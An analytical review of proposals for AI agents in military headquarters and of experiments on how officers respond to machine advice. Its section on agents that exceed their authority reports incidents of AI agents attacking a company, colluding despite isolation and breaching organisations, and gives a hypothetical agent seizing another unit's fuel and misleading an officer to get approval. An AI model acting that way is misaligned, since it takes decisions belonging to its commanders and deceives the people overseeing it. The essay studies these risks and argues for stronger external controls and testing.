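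This design depends on the links between agents. If jamming cuts those links, each section may develop its own picture of the battle, and two sections could then assign the same guns to different jobs. An enemy could also leave the links open and feed false intelligence into them. Each section would still have people who know their field and could carry on by radio or on paper, though far fewer than today.

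In the Relational Staff, software replaces most of the staff sections. Agents for intelligence, logistics, artillery and other functions form clusters, each of which can run a whole planning cycle within seconds. Jensen and Strohmeyer call these clusters "netdoms", a term from the sociologist Harrison White. The person who chooses between their plans, usually the commander, is a "switcher". The commander might tell one cluster to plan a defence that draws the enemy into a prepared killing ground, and another to plan an artillery attack that breaks up the enemy's advance before it starts. The commander can also have one cluster look for faults in another's plan, or give a cluster a personal collection of military history to work from.

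In this design, the person judges complete plans and sees little of how the agents made them, so the quality of the result depends on whether one officer asks the right questions. Jensen and Strohmeyer expect good switchers to be scarce, and think China might try to blackmail or assassinate them before a war began. If a network failure cuts a switcher off from the clusters, few other people are left to do the planning.

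The Adaptive Staff organises people and agents around planning, carrying out the plan and assessing the results, instead of dividing them by subject. Jensen and Strohmeyer give the example of a commander who wants to defend a ridgeline and a river. A small staff works out possible plans with a planning agent, which draws on doctrine and past campaigns. Operations agents then adjust those plans for unit readiness, supplies and possible enemy routes. There are two feedback loops, one between the people and the planning agent and one among the agents alone.

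The commander still chooses the plan, but it is never final. Suppose she approves a plan for the defence at 06:00. By 09:00 the agents have received a report that a bridge cannot carry tanks, and have changed the plan to place the reserve five kilometres further north. Someone has to decide whether this change is a detail or amounts to a new plan that needs her approval. Jensen and Strohmeyer call for explicit decision thresholds but do not say where to set them.

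Jamming could slow this staff down, because its agents may wait for updates that never arrive. False reports could do more harm, since each revision would build on the last. Jensen and Strohmeyer also warn that feedback loops could delay a commander who needs to give a quick order on instinct, for example during an enemy landing.

### Why the Adaptive Staff came out best

Jensen and Strohmeyer assembled more than 200 texts on the sociologists' theories, military staffs, and American and Chinese doctrine. They used three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to design a staff from each theory, list its strengths and weaknesses, assess how it would cope with three Chinese campaigns, and score the designs. The researchers discussed the models' output in three workshops, each with about ten officers who had more than ten years' experience. The study did not try the designs in a headquarters.

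The average scores were as follows.

| Chinese campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Published overall average | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The models rated the Adaptive Staff above the other designs mainly because it could keep revising its plans and would not give China a single set of valuable targets to destroy. But Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that the second advantage depends on a dispersed, resilient network with enough computing power. The design's high rating against attacks on its network therefore rests partly on the assumption that the network would survive.

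The Relational Staff scored highest in the landing scenario, so Jensen's statement in Defense One that the Adaptive Staff did better than its rivals "in each case" is not true of each campaign, though it may be true of each language model's overall scores. The Adaptive Staff's published average of 4.39 also looks wrong. The other two overall figures are simple averages of the three campaigns, but the Adaptive Staff's three scores average 4.23. With that figure it would still come first, but its lead over the Relational Staff would be 0.33 instead of 0.49.

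Jensen and Strohmeyer report that the differences are statistically significant. Each design received 90 scores, or ten from each model for each campaign if they divided the runs equally. A significant result from that many scores shows that the models rated one design higher fairly consistently, but not that the design was better, just as asking three officers the same question ten times would not reveal whether their favourite plan worked. The models were also scoring staffs that they had helped to invent, and they may have given higher scores to the one whose description best matched the study's emphasis on speed and adaptation.

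Jensen and Strohmeyer list among their findings that smaller staffs generated more workable options faster than conventional ones, but their published scores do not include a conventional staff. To establish that smaller staffs do better, they would need to give both kinds the same problem and measure how long each took and how good its plans were. They describe their results as "only illustrative". Their main recommendation, which is much better supported than the ranking, is several years of war games between competing designs, with regular reports to Congress.

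Jensen and Strohmeyer give a reason to prefer the Relational Staff at the start of a blockade, when a misjudged move could begin a wider war. Their example is the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban missile crisis. A person choosing between whole plans might notice a political signal that agents would miss. Jensen and Strohmeyer still choose the Adaptive Staff for its speed once the situation is clearer, but a commander could hardly replace one staff with another in the middle of a crisis.

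Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* discloses that its only direct sponsor was the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Strohmeyer directs agentic warfare and strategy at Scale AI, which sells AI systems to the department. He had earlier run a series of experiments for the same office, and the study recommends a follow-on to that series. The researchers used Scale AI's Donovan platform to prepare the texts for the language models.

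Scale AI promotes its own plan for using agents in military planning and command. Two of its executives called for a new staff structure in War on the Rocks and disclosed their commercial interest in the subject. These interests make independent testing of the three designs more important, though they don't show that the designs are bad. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves want evaluators from outside the department.

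Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around agents. In their experience at the Army War College, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about terrain or remember earlier work over a long task. An agent needs all three abilities because it performs a series of tasks without a person checking each one. Current models may do better than the one they used. But the CSIS study cannot settle their objection, because it used language models' answers about how agents would perform, without testing any.

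### SYNTHComm

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the American National Defense University, start from the question of who controls the agents. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), they propose a model called synthesized command, or SYNTHComm, which they summarise as "the system performs; the human evaluates".

In this model, a system's freedom depends on its task. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies objects in sensor data may do a good deal on its own, but designating a target or attacking it requires a person's immediate evaluation and approval. Three groups share control. Designers write the system's basic logic, commanders set the mission's limits, and supervisors in the field stay in contact with the system while it works and can override or stop it. An archive records what the system did and what its operators told it, so investigators can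 reconstruct a decision.

Annett and Giordano accept that human evaluation takes time, but they think the delay is worth it because only people can judge whether an attack is proportionate. They also require the system to warn a person about any anomaly early enough for that person to prevent harm. This requirement is demanding. If a drone will reach its target in 8 seconds and a supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand the warning, even a clearly displayed warning comes too late.

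The 2025 proposal does not specify what the system should do when it loses contact with its supervisor. An army would have to choose a default, and every option carries a risk. An air defence system that stops when the link fails leaves soldiers exposed to the next missile. If it carries on, it may fire at a friendly aircraft that the supervisor would have recognised. The archive, if it survived, could be used only afterwards, to establish what happened.

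In April 2026, Annett and Giordano developed the model in two articles. The first, *Losing the Loop*, explains how a commander can lose control without giving up the right to decide. Software ranks the information, frames the problem and narrows the options before the commander sees them. If the army then measures the result with the same data, it may mistake agreement within the system for success on the ground. For example, a program that wrongly classifies a warehouse as a weapons store could count the warehouse's destruction as proof that the strike worked.

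The second article, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, sets out five levels of autonomy and the part a person should play at each:

- **Levels 1 and 2:** the AI system analyses data or shapes possible plans. A person makes the decision and must question the system's assumptions.
- **Level 3:** the system carries out limited tasks. A person supervises, with fixed points at which he or she must review the work.
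- **Level 4:** the system selects and carries out actions within an approved set of missions. People exercise authority earlier, when they design and authorise it.
- **Level 5:** the system directs its own actions in complex surroundings. Nobody oversees it at the moment it acts, so control depends on earlier testing and on limits in doctrine.

Unlike Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this one specifies what the person has to do as well as what the machine does. Annett and Giordano want commanders to move up or down the levels according to the mission. High-risk situations call for more human involvement, while urgent ones can justify more autonomy with safeguards. Many of the hardest situations are both high-risk and urgent. When twenty missiles are approaching a crowded port, the risk is a reason to have a person decide and the lack of time is a reason not to, and the model has no rule for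 which should prevail.

They also call for compulsory human checkpoints when an operation reaches a defined threshold of escalation. A commander could use these checkpoints to solve the problem of the Adaptive Staff's changing plan. Moving a supply convoy might need no new approval, while moving the reserve or adding a target would need hers. The checkpoints would only work if the agents could not relabel a large change as a small one, or reach the same result through a series of changes that each fell below the threshold.

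### Setting the commander's intent before the options

A month later the two scholars went further in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), calling final human approval of each strike a solution "as obvious as it is wrong". They argue that by the time an officer approves a strike, algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring approval at every step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They therefore want to build the commander's intent into the software before it generates any options.

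Suppose a commander must take a bridge by nightfall. Under the usual arrangement, software might offer her five plans, all of which shell the town beside it. She can reject all five, but the deadline makes that difficult. Under the new proposal, she would first tell the software not to shell within 500 metres of the hospital, and that a two-hour delay is acceptable if it spares the town. It would then search only for plans that meet those conditions. She would have influenced every option, including the ones she never read, which would be better than choosing from the top of a long list.

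But commanders do not always know what they want until they see the consequences. A commander may be willing to wait two hours in general, but change her mind when she learns that the delay would leave a surrounded company without ammunition. If the software has already discarded every faster plan, she may never discover that she had this choice. It would help if the software also showed her one or two plans that broke her conditions, clearly marked, so that she could reconsider those conditions.

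The proposal has a mathematical version, borrowed from the way engineers filter signals. A(f) stands for the agent's activity, spread over a range of frequencies f. Low frequencies represent things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and government policy. High frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and the result, S(f), is what the system actually does. If the weighting works as it does in an ordinary filter, then:

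S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

This works like turning down the treble on a music player. In a hypothetical case, a commander might set the weight W at 1 for the purpose of the mission, which leaves it unchanged, and at 0.2 for sudden changes of direction near a town. A reaction with a strength of 10 would then be reduced to 2. Over open sea, where a quick reaction endangers fewer civilians, she might raise the weight to 0.8, and the same reaction would be reduced only to 8.

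This works for things that come in degrees, such as how readily a drone changes course. It is hard to apply to a decision to fire, which is either yes or no. Someone must still choose the weighted score at which firing is allowed. Annett and Giordano are adding fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics that allows a statement to be partly true, but someone would still have to make that choice. Their proposal also includes fixed constraints, which are better suited to rules such as never attacking a hospital. The text of their paper defines S(f) as the system's behaviour, but the caption to their diagram calls it supervisory constraints. They report no test of the model.

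If the network failed, limits built into the software would stay with the system, so a drone out of contact would still have the rule about the hospital. But the commander could not change the rules until the link returned. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at noon, a drone programmed at dawn might keep fighting unless someone had given it a time limit.

The 2025 version and the latest one share a name but differ substantially. The first required a person to approve each attack, whereas the latest shifts authority from real-time decisions to the design of the system that produces them. Annett and Giordano say responsibility should expand to cover that design. The new arrangement resembles the rocket battery's pre-approved fire missions on a much larger scale, and it has the same weakness, because the commander may never have decided on a particular attack.

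A headquarters could use both versions, building in intent at the start and requiring a person's approval for the gravest actions. An article from INSS, the university's research institute, takes roughly this approach. Under its proposal, a human would be in the loop for decisions that commit a country to a course of action, and on the loop where speed matters more. A third arrangement, "near the loop", would let people keep adjusting the intent and thresholds that guide the system.

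### A corps headquarters made of software

The US Army's Command and General Staff College has tried something more modest than these designs, but with real people. In the exercise that Small Wars Journal describes, 61 students spent two weeks acting as the staff of an infantry division crossing a river. They needed a corps headquarters, the next level up, to supply intelligence and respond to their plans. The college had only one officer to play that role, a medical officer with little experience of targeting, so a language model produced most of the corps's work.

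The instructors gave the model Army manuals, the corps's original order and the students' own plans. It generated reports on the enemy, assessed the damage from strikes and described what neighbouring divisions were doing. When the instructors told it that one of those divisions had fallen 12 hours behind, it produced two new intelligence questions about the gap that might open between the units. It also invented a mass migration that caused unrest behind the division's lines, giving the students a civil problem to solve during the crossing.

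In earlier years, the corps's intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages, but the model's averaged 20 and included guidance on reallocating aircraft and an updated commander's intent. The students in the exercise could work from this statement of purpose even though no commander had ever held it. If a real corps issued the text, its commander would need to have formed the intent, or at least have read and adopted it.

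Thad Weist, the instructor who wrote the account, was impressed that by the third day the model could project the enemy's movements five days ahead. The staff had been feeding the model's earlier summaries back into it. This made the story more consistent, but the consistency is little evidence that the model could predict a real enemy, because the model was supplying much of the information about the simulated one. In a real headquarters, the same practice could produce the closed loop that Annett and Giordano describe, in which each report confirms the last and nobody checks them against what is happening on the ground.

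Weist warns that the model can invent plausible damage reports, that officers short of time may accept them, and that long documents can be shallow. He gives no error rate, does not compare the exercise with a corps headquarters run by people, and does not describe taking the model away to see how the students coped. The exercise does show that one person with an AI system can keep a large staff supplied with directions and information. That is very useful for training, but in an operation it could leave one tired officer as the only human check on everything a division receives from above.

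### An agent at the commander's side

A thought experiment in The Cove describes a similar arrangement at a lower level of command, in a battlegroup of roughly 600 to 1,200 soldiers. Its AI agent, Niner+, is named after the radio callsign that Western armies often use for a battlegroup's commander. Niner+ has trained with one commander for years and built a detailed record of how that person thinks. It checks the commander's draft intent, plays out each plan tens of thousands of times and warns when fatigue seems to be affecting a decision, but the commander has the final say.

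Electricity is the first practical difficulty, because a battlegroup headquarters already needs noisy generators for its laptops and radios. Commanders also usually leave the headquarters during a battle to be near their troops, and a computer powerful enough to run the agent may not fit in their vehicle. If they connect to one elsewhere, the enemy can detect the signal and attack its source. Some commanders might stay in the headquarters to keep the agent's help, but they would then be unable to see the battle and might lose their soldiers' trust.

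If the agent fails, the commander must return to methods they may have stopped practising. The Cove article compares this to the decline of the map and compass, and is pessimistic about avoiding the loss of skill. Regular exercises without the agent seem the obvious remedy, but armies would have to hold them even when time was short and the agent was working well.

Niner+ could weaken the human staff without anyone intending it. Suppose its assessment differs from that of the battlegroup's intelligence officer, a young captain who arrived three weeks ago. The commander has worked with the agent for years and will probably trust it more. If this happens several times, the captain may stop arguing. The headquarters would then have lost a second opinion when it most needed one, even though the intelligence officer's post was still filled.

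The article's most original problem arises when the commander is killed. The next officer takes over by law, but has only a few minutes of experience with the battlegroup, while Niner+ has years. If the new commander does whatever Niner+ recommends, the agent is in command in practice. Switching it off would discard its knowledge mid-battle. An army could reduce the problem by training deputies with the same agent and deciding in advance which of its functions would continue after a commander's death.

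### Agents that exceed their authority

All of these designs assume that agents will stay within the authority people have given them: Niner+ will advise but not send orders, the Adaptive Staff's operations agents will adjust a plan without quietly replacing it, and the agents in SYNTHComm will keep to their weights and constraints. However, Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, warn that an agent may exceed the commander's intent by doing something nobody programmed or expected, which they figuratively call "insubordination by algorithm".

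Several reports in 2026 described AI agents acting outside their intended limits. OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated and worked together. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI in September shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

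These incidents show that developers with expert staff and good reason to contain their AI agents could not always do so. The agents were not working in military headquarters, and the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often a planning agent would exceed its instructions. But a headquarters would give an agent strong reasons to test its limits, because its task would be to defeat an opponent who was trying to stop it.

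The problem could arise in routine work. Suppose an operations agent is told to keep a brigade supplied with fuel and is allowed to redirect that brigade's own lorries. It finds that the brigade will run out by midnight and redirects a convoy belonging to a neighbouring brigade. The first brigade's commander sees that her fuel problem has been solved, while the neighbouring commander learns what happened when his tanks stop. The agent has made a decision that belonged to the division's commander, even though it achieved the goal it was given and nobody was attacked unlawfully.

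Mission command makes such cases harder to detect, because an agent must sometimes depart from its instructions to be useful. A human officer who took the fuel could explain why, and would know that a superior might punish a bad decision. An army cannot rely on the threat of punishment to restrain an agent, or on the agent's written explanation, which may not match what produced its action. It therefore needs to specify much more exactly what an agent may change.

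None of the designs fully solves this. In the Networked Staff, specialists could notice an odd request in their own field, but perhaps only after another agent had acted on it. The Relational Staff offers rival plans, which could expose an agent that had gone too far. But clusters built on the same language model may share the same fault, and METR's finding is a reason not to assume they are independent. The Adaptive Staff looks most vulnerable, because one of its two loops contains only agents.

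SYNTHComm comes closer, since its 2025 version includes cutoffs, a supervisor who can intervene and a record of what the system did. But a supervisor will intervene only after noticing that something is wrong, and the fuel convoy would have looked like a success. The 2026 version relies more on limits built into the software. A weight makes an action less likely without ruling it out, and even a fixed rule does little if the agent can find a way around it.

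A stronger safeguard would enforce the limit outside the agent. The logistics system could reject any instruction to move another brigade's lorries unless an officer from the division had approved it with a separate key. Jensen and Strohmeyer recommend divided networks and "zero-trust" security, which checks every request even if it comes from inside the system, to stop Chinese hackers from moving around a headquarters. An army could apply the same checks to its own agents. The agent could then draft an instruction to take the convoy, but the system would not carry it out without the officer's approval.

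Such controls can also fail, as the developers' experience suggests, and they limit only what an agent does directly. An agent could still describe the neighbouring brigade's fuel as surplus and persuade an officer to approve the transfer. To check the claim, the officer would need time to read the other brigade's own figures, from a source the agent could not alter.

Before giving agents any real authority, an army could measure how serious the problem is. It could run exercises in which an agent can succeed only by exceeding its instructions, and record how often it does so, how often the staff notice and how long they take to notice. It could then repeat the exercises with the network jammed. None of the proposals reports a test of this kind.

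## Tests of how officers respond to machine advice

Every design for a headquarters that uses AI relies on an officer to reject bad output. Several research teams have measured how readily people reject it. Their participants were mostly cadets, students and online volunteers, and no lives depended on their answers. The results vary widely. Cadets at West Point seldom followed a wrong recommendation from an algorithm, while students in California usually changed their minds about whether a target was an enemy when a robot randomly disagreed with them.

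### The aircraft test at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey, which took about 12 minutes and earned a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from an identical 2022 survey of nine countries who were 25 or under and had some university education.

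Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an enemy by comparing its wings and tail with a guide. They did five practice rounds and then ten harder ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. After they answered, a supposed teammate usually recommended an answer, and they could then change theirs. The teammate was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. The researchers randomly made the advice right or wrong, regardless of what they had told participants about the testing.

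The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. The results section gives rates of 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, but the paper's summary statistics give 14 and 23 per cent, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The cadets switched about as often when the advice came from an AI (6.5 per cent) as when it came from a human (6.1 per cent). They responded more to what the researchers told them about testing, switching after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from an adviser described as well tested and 4.6 per cent from one described as still in testing. The public switched about equally often whether the adviser was described as well tested or still in testing.

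Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets base their trust on evidence. That is generally sensible, but the information about testing was useless in this experiment because the well-tested adviser was wrong as often as the other one. An officer who has only a contractor's word that a system passed its tests could be misled in the same way.

The main result comes from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI's advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 (3.9 per cent) and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). When the researchers looked only at rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. The cadets' odds of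 being misled were therefore about 40 per cent of the public's.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. They knew more about AI, and on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed. They were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. The public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took the test three years after the public, by which time many people had seen chatbots make mistakes.

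The experiment did not vary anyone's training, so it did not directly test the claim in Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz, one of the researchers, told the outlet that the results suggest such training could be effective, but that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He and his co-authors want to repeat the test with sergeants, mid-career officers and members of other services.

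### Rejecting advice that is right

Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, which they defined as failing to follow correct advice from the AI. They report rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their aversion.

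The aversion figures are probably much too high. Each of the 236 cadets did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included advice from an AI, so there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The researchers say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which would leave roughly half of these, but they counted 516. So they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, saw that the AI agreed and kept her answer would then count as having rejected good advice, because she did not switch.

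The rates also support this. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of 258 rounds, or 89 per cent. They could see the aircraft, so a rate that high is hard to believe unless most of them already had the right answer. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion. Kahn and colleagues warn that they cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

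The design also favours people who ignore the machine. A cadet who never changed an answer would have a perfect score for avoiding automation bias. Ignoring the advice does little harm when it is right only half the time, but it would be a serious fault in an officer whose system was right 95 times in 100.

A crew's mistake can be deadly even when its machine has the correct information, as the case of the USS Vincennes shows. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgment. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's data showed the airliner climbing, while crew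 members reported that it was descending.

In 2003 a Patriot crew made the opposite mistake and accepted their system's wrong classification of a British jet. People had the final say in both cases, so keeping a human in the loop was not enough to prevent either mistake. The Vincennes's crew also may not have distrusted their system. Someone who expects an attack may misread a display, and training people to be more sceptical of machines would not help with that.

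### What senior officers say they would trust

Senior officers have more influence than cadets over which systems an army adopts and how it uses them. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the services draw their future generals and admirals. He ran the survey in October 2023 and received nearly 100 good responses, according to his earlier summary for the Brookings Institution, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024).

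Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI technology to fight an equally powerful enemy. A program randomly varied nine features of the technology and its results, such as its purpose, its accuracy, how many civilians died and which other country used it. The officers then rated their trust on a scale from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the features varied independently, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one changed the ratings on average.

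He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives his estimates for the features that mattered and their equivalents on the original scale.

| Change in the scenario | Change in trust (0 to 1) | In points on the 1 to 5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
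| Full autonomy instead of control shared with people | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of carrying out strikes | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |

Civilian deaths mattered most to the officers by a wide margin. One wrote that such deaths would be acceptable if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or France also had it. The officers trusted systems under American regulation almost exactly as much as those under international regulation, which Lushenko emphasises.

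The officers wanted people to keep some control, especially over strikes. "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision", one wrote. But they trusted manually operated systems less than those in which people and software shared control. Their average trust in fully autonomous systems was 0.59, slightly above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Of the averages Lushenko discusses, only the one for systems with the highest civilian death toll fell below the midpoint, at 0.47. The officers' trust seems to have been more conditional than low, though Lushenko describes them as sceptical.

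These ratings show what officers approve of, which may differ from what they would do. The scenarios stated how many civilians had died and how many soldiers the technology had saved. An officer looking at a recommendation does not know these outcomes and has to guess whether the system is right. As Lushenko acknowledges, a survey also leaves out the anxiety and sleep loss of a real crisis.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenarios describe battlefield technology. He argues that officers probably apply the same standards at every level of war and suggests that researchers who disagree could write scenarios about subjects such as deterrence or ending a war. Yet a colonel might reasonably trust software to guide a drone and still reject its advice on whether to negotiate.

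In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students at American universities to become officers. He reports that they trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when these contributed most to the mission. The West Point cadets look more cautious, but their study recorded decisions, while Lushenko's survey asked for opinions about imaginary systems. Young officers may not all use AI in the same way.

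### "The machine said it was okay"

The US Army War College has watched officers use AI in a group, which is closer to how a headquarters works. Wilcox and Metcalf describe two of its exercises from July 2025.

On 18 July, officers on a course for army headquarters staff played a game set in the Pacific. After problems in earlier games, the organisers discouraged one team from using AI at the start. As soon as the rules allowed it, the team asked the software for a plan. The plan looked sound, and the players took thirty minutes to realise that it needed resources they did not have. Even then, one of them defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that relying on the software delayed the necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

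Wilcox and Metcalf attribute this to automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea one considers. Anchoring fits the whole team better. Only one player is on record as deferring to the machine after the flaw came to light, but everyone had spent half an hour working from its plan. People also become attached to a first plan from a colleague, and Wilcox and Metcalf do not say how often that happened in teams without AI.

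In an exercise on 1 July, student strategists wrote a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack with advice from software. They did not simply follow the advice, since their final proposal was far less aggressive than the software's first recommendation. But they never considered Taiwan, and the software's advice did not include it. The instructor who led the exercise noticed the omission at the end.

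The West Point experiment could not measure this kind of mistake, because participants always answered before the AI did and never had to notice something it had failed to raise. Some Central Command staff may have made a similar mistake before the Minab strike, when they assumed Maven would warn them about old intelligence. In the War College exercise, however, neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, so the students might also have overlooked it without the software.

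These are anecdotes about a tool built on GPT-4o. Newer models might well flag the missing resources or mention Taiwan, but people may also check them less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a planning tool makes ten mistakes in 100 plans and the staff catch seven, so three get through. A better tool might make only two mistakes, but the staff might have stopped checking and miss both. Fewer mistakes would get through, but the officers would no longer be a safeguard.

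### Decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference than Kahn and colleagues did. They ran one experiment with 135 students at the University of California, Merced, and another with 423 American adults online. The participants, who were not soldiers, controlled an imaginary armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

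In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that its opinions were random, and never learned whether their answers were right.

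When the robot disagreed, the students changed their identification 58 per cent of the time and the online participants 67 per cent. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent among the students and from 65 to 41 per cent among the online participants. The robot disagreed in half of the rounds, and people almost always kept their answers when it agreed, so accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much.

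The robot's appearance made little difference. Students followed a life-size humanoid in the room no more than its image on a screen. In the online experiment, people changed their identification 68 per cent of the time when an expressive humanoid disagreed with them, and 65 per cent when a plain machine that showed its answer as text did. An army is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by making its software look less human.

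Participants deferred to the robot less when it recommended reclassifying civilians as enemies than when it recommended the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to persuade to cause harm than to avoid it. This is mildly encouraging, but many participants still deferred in the first case, which is the more dangerous one.

The participants had some reason to listen to the robot. They were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is nearly guessing should listen to an adviser who knows more. The participants were wrong to believe that the robot knew more, but the experiment gave them no good way to check. Officers are often in a similar position when they approve a strike, since they may never learn who was in the building.

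Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied people who knew their adviser much better. For three months, 62 American military cadets took part in command exercises with an assistant that gathered intelligence and checked targets. The assistant was a robot with a human-like face for 41 of them and a person for the other 21. The cadets then answered an imaginary wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million.

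After the cadets chose, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About half changed their answers, 20 of the 41 with a robot assistant and 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Some ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first.

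All the cadets received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no group answered three times without advice, so some may have changed their minds simply because they thought about the question again. No more than 8 per cent in either round wrote anything like "just following" the assistant's orders. Several cadets advised by a robot said they did not trust a computer's morals, yet the robot group shifted as much as the other group. Asking officers whether they defer to a machine may therefore be a poor way to find out.

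### Responsibility and instructions

An officer who accepts a machine's advice may also feel less responsible for what follows. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions*, Salatino and colleagues (2025) had military cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack, depending on whether enemies were present and how likely the attack was to cause collateral damage. The cadets reported taking less responsibility when they worked with either of two AI systems.

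The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling that one's own action has caused something. Psychologists often measure this indirectly, for example by asking people how much time passed between an action and its effect, because the gap tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the effect. By the indirect measure, the cadets' sense of agency was higher in morally difficult situations. So they could feel that they had acted and still say they were less responsible. An officer who felt this way would be just as responsible in law, but might have less reason to check a target carefully.

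Armies also shape how people feel about refusing orders. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a brain-imaging study of officer cadets and civilians, reports that the cadets felt less agency than the civilians when they disobeyed orders, even when they did so for someone else's benefit. The researchers suggest that disobedience may be a more complicated decision for cadets. A soldier may therefore find it harder to refuse an instruction than to disregard advice.

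In all the AI experiments so far, the machine gave advice that participants were free to reject. The best evidence about instructions comes from civilian workplaces. In four experiments with 1,701 participants, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) found that employees were less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. This was partly because they saw the AI as having less of a mind. Their age and general tendency to comply also made a difference.

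This suggests that soldiers would be less likely to do something wrong on a machine's orders than on an officer's, which could be good news. But Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors*, found that people also followed ethical advice less when it came from an AI supervisor, because they worried less about how it would judge them. A soldier willing to ignore a machine's instruction to shell a clinic might therefore also ignore its warning that a building was a clinic.

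A machine adviser seems to have about as much influence as a human one. The cadets in the aircraft test and the wartime dilemma treated the two much alike. So did participants in Wolff's doctoral experiments at the University of Regensburg, in which AI and human advisers explained their views on moral dilemmas instead of simply telling people what to do. The supervisors in Xu and colleagues' experiments also gave advice, so a machine's claim to be in charge may be what weakens its influence, even when its messages are polite.

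None of these employees faced a court-martial for disobedience. Soldiers know that a machine's message may have a person's authority behind it, as when a commander orders a battery to fire on whatever targets the system sends. They might fear that commander's judgment even if they did not care how the software judged them.
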